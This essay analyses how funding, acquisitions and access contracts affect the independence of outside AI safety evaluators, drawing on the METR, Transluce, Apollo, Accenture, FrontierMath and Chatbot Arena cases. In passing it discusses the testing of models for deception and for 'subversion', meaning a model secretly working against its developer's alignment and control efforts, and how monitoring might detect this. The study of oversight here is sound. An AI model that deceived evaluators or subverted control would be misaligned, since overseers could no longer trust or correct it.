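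Apple's entry into an app market reduced the number of new competitors by about 22% on average and had no detectable effect on how many left. Existing developers moved from free to paid apps, even though Apple's product was free. But many markets showed no effect, and the effects in others often went in opposite directions. Price increases were about 12 times as large when Apple built a feature into the phone's operating system as when it released a separate app. Apps that differed from Apple's product gained user ratings, while the closest substitutes gained little or may have lost out.

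Other results are also mixed. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's launches helped other developers, while Google's reduced their user numbers. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on the Chinese retailer JD.com in which sellers' prices and revenues were higher after the platform entered their markets. However, JD.com had entered only 18 of nearly 2,300 product markets in the month studied, too few to show that its entry caused the difference. *Friends or foes?*, Zhu's 2019 survey of the field, concluded that both the motives for entry and its effects vary.

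Labs compete with outside evaluators when they build their own safety tests. The platform studies give no general answer on whether this kind of competition helps or hurts outsiders, but they suggest that evaluators whose methods closely resemble the lab's have the most to lose. They also suggest that the harm may take the form of new evaluators never starting up, which is easy to overlook because established ones carry on as before.

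### How dependent firms protect themselves

One defence is multihoming, or working with several platforms at once. In *Competing with the platform*, Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi (2024) studied how developers responded when Apple released Files, an app for managing documents, in September 2017. Developers who also sold apps on Google's store shifted effort there. Those who worked only with Apple put more effort into their Apple apps, including ones that Files did not threaten. Developers barely reacted when Microsoft and SanDisk released competing apps, which suggests that they had responded to Files because Apple owned the platform, and not merely because it was a large new rival.

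Firms choose whether to multihome, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi matched similar firms to reduce this problem. If evaluators behave the same way, one that works with a single lab may respond to pressure by committing further to that lab. An evaluator that works with several labs could shift its effort among them, but this would not benefit the public the way an app developer's move might benefit its customers. An app developer that moves to Google's store has largely solved its problem. If METR moved its effort from OpenAI to Anthropic, METR would be safer, but OpenAI's models would get less scrutiny.

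A start-up that takes investment from a large corporation gains money and manufacturing help, but the corporation may copy its technology. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examined such investments in five US technology industries over 25 years. Start-ups accepted risky partners when they needed resources that only established firms could provide, and when they could protect themselves through secrecy or by delaying the relationship. *The Interplay of Legal Temporal and Social Defenses* (Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, 2012) explains that an older start-up depends less on its partner and has other assets around its technology that make copying less useful. Delay also has no explicit upfront cost, whereas legal protection is expensive for a firm with little money.

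Evaluators can use the same defences, with some complications:

- Timing: an evaluator can build a reputation and a donor base before it accepts deep access. METR had published evaluations for more than three years before OpenAI's embedded pilot. A new evaluator whose first project takes place inside a lab has no such record to fall back on.
- Secrecy: an evaluator can keep its test questions private, but outsiders then find it harder to check its work.
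- Third parties: a start-up may have a well-connected investor who can warn others about a corporation that behaves badly. Donors, governments or a coalition of evaluators could do this for an evaluator, provided that its contract lets it tell them what happened.

Katila and colleagues examined which partnerships formed. Their evidence shows that founders acted as if secrecy and timing would protect them, but not that partners misappropriated less from founders who used these defenses.

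### From sales to judgements

These studies measure products, updates, prices, ratings and new competitors, but not honesty. A seller can drop a product line, or a developer can raise an app's price, without misleading anyone. An evaluator can soften its conclusions while keeping its budget, staff and publication rate, and it would look healthy by every measure in these studies.

Amazon can also take a seller's profit without the seller's cooperation, whereas a lab that wants a favourable report needs the evaluator to keep writing under its own name. Results about competition therefore provide little evidence about whether a lab would influence an evaluator's wording. They are better evidence that dependent organisations notice who has power over them and redirect their work in response, sometimes before anyone asks.

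### When platforms withdraw access

Platforms can also cut off something that a dependent firm needs, which is closer to an evaluator's situation. *Friends or foes?* describes Meerkat, an app that let people broadcast live video to their Twitter followers. Twitter bought a rival, Periscope, then cut off Meerkat's access to the data on who followed whom, and Meerkat soon disappeared.

Researchers who study social media resemble evaluators even more, because they too produce findings about the company that supplies their data. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, the interface through which researchers' software collected posts. Access at the scale many of them needed reportedly cost $42,000 a month or more. That September the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of such researchers, surveyed 167 academics and civil-society researchers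 for Reuters. Most of the projects they reported had been cancelled (30), had stalled (47) or had switched to another platform (27), while 47 were continuing. The survey cannot isolate the effect of the new prices, because many respondents also feared that the company would sue them.

Twitter made the change under a new owner, Elon Musk, who wanted revenue, and it affected friendly and hostile researchers alike. An evaluator on good terms with a lab could lose access in the same way if the lab's management changed or it came under financial pressure.

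In the model of candour from the previous section, this kind of risk gives the evaluator less to lose by being candid. Future access was worth 4 to the evaluator, with a discount factor of 0.8. If there is also a 25% chance each year that the lab ends access for unrelated reasons, the effective discount factor falls to 0.6 and future access is worth only 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. Unreliable access is still a poor way to protect candour, because an evaluator that expects to lose access has little reason to build the expertise that makes its candour informative.

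Meta's closure of CrowdTangle is a different case because Meta owned the research tool itself. CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. It began as an independent start-up, and Facebook bought it in 2016. Journalists later used it to show how well partisan posts performed on Facebook, which embarrassed the company. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, and offered the Meta Content Library as a replacement. Researchers at universities and nonprofits could apply to use the library, but most commercial newsrooms could not. Meta had also worked with selected academics on studies of the 2020 election, so it was still granting access, but it decided who received it. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives some researchers a legal route to platform data.

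Meta could close CrowdTangle without breaking a promise to any particular researcher, and those who had built years of work on it had no comparable tool to move to. The timing does not prove that Meta closed it because of what researchers had found with it.

### Labs as toolmakers and buyers

AI labs also supply tools that outsiders use to evaluate their models. OpenAI published Evals, a framework for writing and running model tests, in March 2023. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. A Petri user describes a situation, an AI "auditor" holds long simulated conversations with the model under test, and another AI scores the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour such as deception. UK AISI, a government evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly with an early version of Petri.

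Petri saves evaluators a great deal of work, and its open-source code limits Anthropic's power over them. Anthropic cannot take back a copy that someone has already downloaded, whereas Meta could withdraw access to CrowdTangle. Users can also write their own scenarios and choose a different model as the judge. A subtler risk is that most evaluators will keep the default settings. If they start from a lab's list of what counts as misbehaviour, they may share the lab's blind spots, and the lab can train its models against tests it knows outsiders will run. Labs also use evaluators' tools. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, a testing framework from UK AISI.

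Labs have also bought or hired teams that make evaluation tools. OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai in April 2025, and Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop that August. Both start-ups had helped businesses test their AI products. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose open-source software probes AI applications for security flaws, including applications built on rival labs' models. These companies mainly sold tools to developers rather than judging the labs, but buying one can still leave evaluators relying on software that a lab controls.

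OpenAI's approach to Goodfire comes closer to that. *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (The Information, November 2026) reports that Altman and other leaders spoke several times with the Anthropic-backed company while OpenAI was trying to understand how its own AI had caused security breaches that summer. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, describes the talks as covering "a possible acquisition or partnership" and reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire.

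Goodfire reportedly declined OpenAI's approach because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, according to Mowshowitz. It then became one of the four assessors in OpenAI's embedded pilot. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessments and will use the findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. If so, the approach matters less than it would for METR or Apollo Research, whose reports the public is supposed to rely on. But Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns, and readers of those publications should know that OpenAI considered buying the company.

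Other reported talks show that labs are interested in neighbouring businesses. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI was in early discussions to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. In May, The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks to buy Stainless, which supplies developer tools to OpenAI, for at least $300 million. If a lab bought an evaluator in the same way, it would control an organisation that held a rival's confidential information.

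The prospect of a takeover could affect an evaluator's judgement even if no lab ever makes an offer. Wen and Zhu suggested that developers of popular apps might invest more to attract a buyer. The founders and investors of a commercial evaluator could have a similar reason to impress a lab and avoid antagonising it. A nonprofit such as METR has no shareholders who could profit from a sale, but its staff can still receive job offers from the labs they examine.

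## What public records show about who evaluates AI models and who pays

Evaluators need money every year, whereas takeovers and job offers are occasional. The broadest attempt to trace that money is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), which matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders.

The study mapped 519 evaluations, or about seven per card. Labs did 68% of them internally, and outsiders did the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several labs' cards, and some receive money from labs whose models they help evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a small field of a few government bodies and a few specialised private evaluators, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

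Most of the money behind the outside evaluators comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. Some concentration would happen by chance, but the study found significantly more than chance would produce. In a hypothetical case where 20 grants came at random from 10 funders, the average funder would have made two, but the busiest would typically have made four or five. Only a much higher number, such as ten, would need another explanation.

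Few donors care about risks from advanced AI, and few organisations know how to test for them, so the same names would recur in public records even if nobody were trying to gain influence. But if a major funder left the field, several evaluators would run short of money at once. And if a funder had reasons to protect a particular lab, agreement among the evaluators it supports would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

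The map misses secret funding and any outside reports that a lab chose not to cite in its system card. Because it counts evaluations, a quick automated test can carry as much weight as months of expert work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* used a broader set of sources, 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources, to study subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial. On subjects like these, a count based on system cards will miss much of the work outsiders do.

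### METR: donations and free access

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier lab employees or anyone giving at their direction. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, which is also an evaluator.

The ban covers labs' employees but not their investors. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part in it. Tallinn is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Some of METR's money therefore comes from people who had a financial interest in a company it examines, though this doesn't mean that either man has tried to influence METR.

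METR still relies on labs for information. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, under an unpaid agreement. Its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. It treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counts credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own. By this standard, METR's cash is secure for as long as its grants last, but its free tokens are not.

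Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint testing exercises by the international network of government AI safety institutes. In the joint exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. So evaluators can depend on better-equipped evaluators as well as on labs.

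None of the African projects that controlled their design but not their infrastructure achieved more than partial independence. This is unsurprising, because Adan and colleagues define independence partly as the ability to run adversarial tests without risking access to infrastructure, and an evaluator using someone else's infrastructure could hardly meet that condition. The finding is more useful as a description of how often this situation occurs, though twelve projects, chosen because they were well documented, cannot give a reliable rate.

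### Transluce: donations from labs' employees

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic provided 32% of its revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI provided 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The labs themselves provided none. Together, these donations made up 38% of Transluce's revenue and came from people who worked at two of the companies it might evaluate.

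An unrestricted donation gives the donor no say over any particular project, and the policy rules out funding that would bring editorial control. But 38% of the funding would be hard to replace quickly. Employees also often own shares in their employer, so a report that seriously damaged Anthropic could annoy donors who work there and lose them money.

The figure may also understate the connection, because the policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked at a lab when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic last year and still holds shares would not count, although their financial interest could be just as large.

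The donations could also create a bias against OpenAI. Transluce is one of the assessors in OpenAI's embedded pilot, and in 2025 it received more than five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. A donor with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, its policy requires it to disclose funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors and the employees of either, so readers should at least learn about the donations.

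Transluce may accept payment from labs for evaluations in future if it discloses the payment. As of 3 November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

### Accenture: a paid evaluator that is also a business partner

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years.

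Anthropic will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but that neither exists yet. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would also accredit evaluators.

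The fee may be the smaller problem, because Accenture could afford to lose it. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal instalments over five years (neither assumption is in the announcement), Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or less than 0.3% of its revenue. A small nonprofit, by contrast, could not afford to lose a third of its income.

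But Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its model Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm that recommends Claude to its clients has a reason to hope its own evaluators find Claude safe. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a week before the Anthropic announcement. Accenture could therefore survive a break with Anthropic, but it also does business with Anthropic's main competitor.

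Financial auditors faced a similar problem when they sold consulting services to the companies they audited. Accenture could reduce it by separating Faculty's evaluators from the staff who sell Claude-based services, and by ensuring that nobody's bonus depends on both evaluations and sales.

### Goodfire: one lab invests and another is examined

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, in a funding round that raised $50 million. In November 2026 Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI, whose leaders had earlier explored buying it. Goodfire may therefore have an investor that would benefit from bad news about OpenAI and a client that would benefit from good news. These pressures might partly cancel out, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Anthropic's influence also depends on the size of its stake, since a small investor without a board seat has little leverage. The public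 announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

All of these arrangements expose an evaluator to influence, but none of the records shows that money or access changed a finding. Funding disclosures don't include drafts to compare with final reports, or matched tests of the same model by funded and unfunded evaluators. Readers can use the disclosures to identify which findings to check more closely and which way any bias would probably run.

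### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for deciding when such ties are acceptable. *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (version 1, 4 December 2025) covers access, resources, the evaluator's freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Evaluators can complete a checklist and publish it with their report, as METR did with its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026.

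The parts that concern independence work as follows:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The "system provider", meaning the company whose model is under test, must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (section 2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and put it into practice. Transluce wrote its policy to meet this requirement.
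- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. One item requires it to disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the system provider holds in it. Another asks whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the provider or a direct competitor.
- **Freedom of analysis.** The evaluator must have autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

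The standard also sets conditions on resources, because an evaluator that cannot test properly may have little to report, even if it is free to say anything. In Adan and colleagues' summary, these conditions include enough time, enough computing power and, at a minimum, the ability to put open-ended queries to the model.

AEF-1 bars control by the examined company and handles most other ties through disclosure. This is reasonable in a young field where nearly everyone with the necessary skills has some connection to a lab, because a strict ban could leave only evaluators who know too little to be useful. But readers must then decide how much a disclosed tie matters, and most have nothing to compare it with.

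The people who wrote the standard also work under it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the authors; they work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio respectively. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the standard among its staff's contributions. Professions often write their own rules at first because nobody else understands the work well enough, but these authors had an interest in a standard their own organisations could meet.

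AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that labs should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The Forum also asks for funding that evaluators can count on keeping after an unflattering report. The letter's more than 100 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It appeared on 18 September 2026, the same day as Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. That agreement does not meet the condition on other business, but Anthropic broke no rule because the letter has no legal force.

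### Bak-Coleman's objections

The most detailed criticism of these arrangements is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), in which the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman mapped ties between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures".

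The comparison is effective on independence in appearance but weaker on independence in fact. An oil company that funds research usually wants to hear that oil is harmless. Many donors to AI safety give money because they think AI is dangerous, so their influence could make evaluators too alarmed as easily as too relaxed. Bak-Coleman, who calls predictions of human extinction "crank claims", might well regard excessive alarm as a bias too. A map of connections also shows a former job and a large current shareholding as one line each, although the shareholding matters much more.

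People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This led to a second post on 3 December 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which argues that the standard has serious loopholes. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is roughly one page, yet AEF-1 does not use the large literature on conflicts of interest.

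One loophole concerns past and future employment. The checklist asks whether staff work for a lab "simultaneously", so an evaluator who left the lab last month can answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One person working on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
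- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI credited as a contributor in its system card for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

The job talks are the most worrying of these, because a person who hopes to be hired has a direct reason to please the company. Former employees are harder to judge, since some remain loyal or still own shares, while others left unhappy with the company. But the case also counts somewhat in METR's favour, because Bak-Coleman's source is METR itself, which disclosed this information even though the checklist had not asked for it.

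Another gap in Section 2.2 is that it prohibits financial control by the company under test but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, or Anthropic an evaluator of OpenAI's, as long as the evaluator disclosed any equity stake. Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire as the example but acknowledges that nobody has shown Anthropic controls it. American heart associations that write treatment guidelines are stricter. They count ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and a panel member with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

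Bak-Coleman also considers the standard too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In a hypothetical case, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father also invests in the company, and the sister offers the founder a well-paid job there during the evaluation. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this, according to Bak-Coleman, although the general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably would. Transluce's own policy requires people to step aside if they have a significant financial interest in the lab, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant, which would not cover a sister.

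Two objections remain. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and AEF-1 doesn't address evaluators' fear of losing future access. A large evaluator could largely resolve the first by asking its major donors about their holdings in frontier labs and publishing the answers, though some donors would object and some would give their money elsewhere.

Every evaluator that works with labs fears losing access, so disclosing that fear would not help readers decide which reports to distrust. Only a change in who controls access would address the problem, and evaluators cannot make that change by writing a standard for themselves.

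The Forum has had little time to answer the second post. METR's conflict policy already contains a broader test than AEF-1's checklist. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should imagine publishing full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". That test would cover the job talks, the sister's shares and the father's charity. Its weakness is that METR judges its own conflicts. The strongest standard would probably combine questions too specific for an evaluator to evade through interpretation with a general test for whatever those questions miss.

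### FrontierMath: a funder the contributors did not know about

In two well-known cases, outsiders learned only afterwards how closely a lab and a tester had been connected. Both cases involve measures of general ability rather than safety evaluations, but the relationships are similar.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. Epoch AI kept the problems private so that labs could not train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

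Around the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement to its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Several mathematicians who had written problems had not known this. In January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement until about the time of o3's launch. He admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

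There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But a lab can benefit from seeing test problems without training on them, such as by using them to choose the strongest version of a model. The best protection is a holdout set, which contains problems whose solutions the lab never receives. If a model does much better on problems the lab has seen than on equally hard ones it hasn't, information about the seen problems has influenced the model. Epoch AI was still preparing a holdout set when OpenAI announced o3's score, so it could not yet make this comparison.

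When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's own test in December. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, the two tests used different selections of problems, and OpenAI may have let its model compute for longer. Epoch AI was willing to publish a result that embarrassed OpenAI, its funder. But the funding was already public knowledge by then, and hiding a poor score would have harmed Epoch AI more than publishing it.

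FrontierMath also shows that the funding map can miss funders. In November 2024, Epoch AI's disclosures showed no link between OpenAI and the benchmark because the contract kept the link secret. Epoch AI has since disclosed OpenAI's funding and ownership alongside the benchmark, and it keeps a holdout set.

### Chatbot Arena: private tests before a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better one. Statistical software turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. The ranking became valuable advertising for labs, and the Arena needed the labs to supply models.

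*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena's votes, while 83 models with openly published weights received about 30% combined. More data helps a lab learn what the Arena's visitors like. Some of the paper's authors had a stake in the ranking because they worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

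Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good and every voter is honest. Suppose luck shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest of ten scores will be nearly 8 points above the true value, and the highest of 27 will be about 10 points above it. Shopping for a favourable credit rating works the same way.

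The Arena's operators replied that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer, and that a lab that tests more versions has not treated anyone unfairly. They also objected to a simulation in the paper in which testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. They argued that if versions differ in quality, picking the best one is good product development, and that new votes after a model's release correct any initial score that was too high by luck.

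Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the effect is. The operators are right that real improvement is not cheating and that new votes reduce the effect of luck. But new votes do not remove the advantage of having learned what the Arena's visitors prefer, and they arrive after the launch, when the press has already reported the first ranking. Meta's launch of Llama 4 showed a related problem. An experimental version tuned for conversation reached second place, but the version Meta released ranked about 32nd when the Arena tested it.

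After that episode, the Arena tightened its rules on what developers must make clear about the models they submit. It also agreed to revise its method of selecting models for comparison, which had favoured the large labs. It turned down the paper's proposal to publish the scores of private versions, because the public cannot test those models for itself.

The Arena's finances have changed more than its rules. In May 2025 the Arena, by then a company, announced it had raised $100 million from investors. That September it began selling evaluations to businesses, including the AI developers it ranks.

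## What access contracts allow evaluators to see and publish

Even an evaluator like METR, which takes no money from labs, needs a lab's agreement to study unreleased models or internal records. The agreement determines what the evaluator can see, what it can publish and what happens when the two sides disagree. These terms varied widely in 2026. In June OpenAI still had to approve METR's text before publication, while in October Anthropic let METR staff work in its offices and kept no veto over their reports.

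| Engagement | Length | What the evaluator can see | The lab's control over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | A short test before release | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI must approve the text |
| METR's assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Internal data, a private version of Anthropic's risk report and about 15 staff interviews | Anthropic can redact anything non-public, but METR can disclose that it did |
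| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Ongoing, announced in October 2026 | Internal tools and systems | No veto, but Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can seek redaction of confidential information, and must confirm some of what employees say |
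| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can seek redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

### Access and payment

METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access of the five. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied six METR employees with company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

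Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Transluce can ask for more as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse without a good explanation.

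Transluce, like METR, is working unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. The labs influence both evaluators mostly by controlling what they examine and what they can publish.

### Who decides what to examine

An evaluator with complete editorial freedom can still miss a problem if the lab has kept it out of the evaluator's assignment. In its assessment at Anthropic, for example, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since the division of computing power is commercially sensitive. Readers know about the check only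 because METR disclosed it.

In OpenAI's pilot, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can design further experiments based on what it finds, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

Apollo Research's assignment is to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Subversion here means a model secretly working against its developer's attempts to align or control it. Because the work is organised around claims, readers can see exactly what Apollo tried to confirm or refute. But three of the claims are negative, and negative claims need a lot of evidence.

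Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no subversion. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of records, or one in 1,000. If OpenAI produced a million such records, they could include up to 1,000 attempts at subversion. If OpenAI picked the 3,000 records, that limit would not hold, because the records it left out might differ from the ones Apollo saw.

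Apollo thinks its access is too narrow for this kind of claim. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at the organisation Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI says the pilot gives Apollo models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Apollo could have every type of record but only for a small part of OpenAI's work.

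### Approval and redaction

A right to approve a report, such as the one OpenAI held over METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, gives a lab more power than a right to redact it. A lab with a right to redact can remove facts, so readers may not learn the reasons for the evaluator's conclusions, but the evaluator still controls those conclusions. METR considers it reasonable for labs to check outside reports for trade secrets, and it was free to publish the parts of its report that relied only on information that is now public.

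Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful but hard to enforce, because the most damaging evidence about a lab's internal systems will usually be confidential too. OpenAI could cite confidentiality even when it objects to a passage because it is unfavourable.

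Transluce has an extra restriction that affects the main benefit of embedding. It will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception work well on a released model but fail on a newer internal one. It could publish only the first result, and readers might conclude that the tests work. Transluce could still warn readers that the restriction had affected its conclusions.

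The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group with authority over OpenAI will know what the public version leaves out. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. But the committee is part of the Foundation, so it can't replace an outside body that could compare the two versions and decide whether each redaction was justified.

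### What employees say

Talking to a lab's researchers is one of the main advantages of working inside it. They know which tests the team rushed, which results were unexpected and which logs are worth reading. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for part of the summer. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can ask OpenAI to attest to it or, if it has access to the monitoring records, look for the gap there. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

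The rule has some merit. Employees may speak more freely if a casual remark can't appear in a public report, and they are sometimes wrong about what other teams do. An official statement is also more useful to readers than an anonymous one, because people can hold the company to it later. But outsiders most want to hear what employees believe and the company would rather not confirm, and Apollo has to find its own proof of those claims. The rule therefore makes access to records more important, because if that access is narrow, Apollo may be unable to follow up on a remark and so unable to use it.

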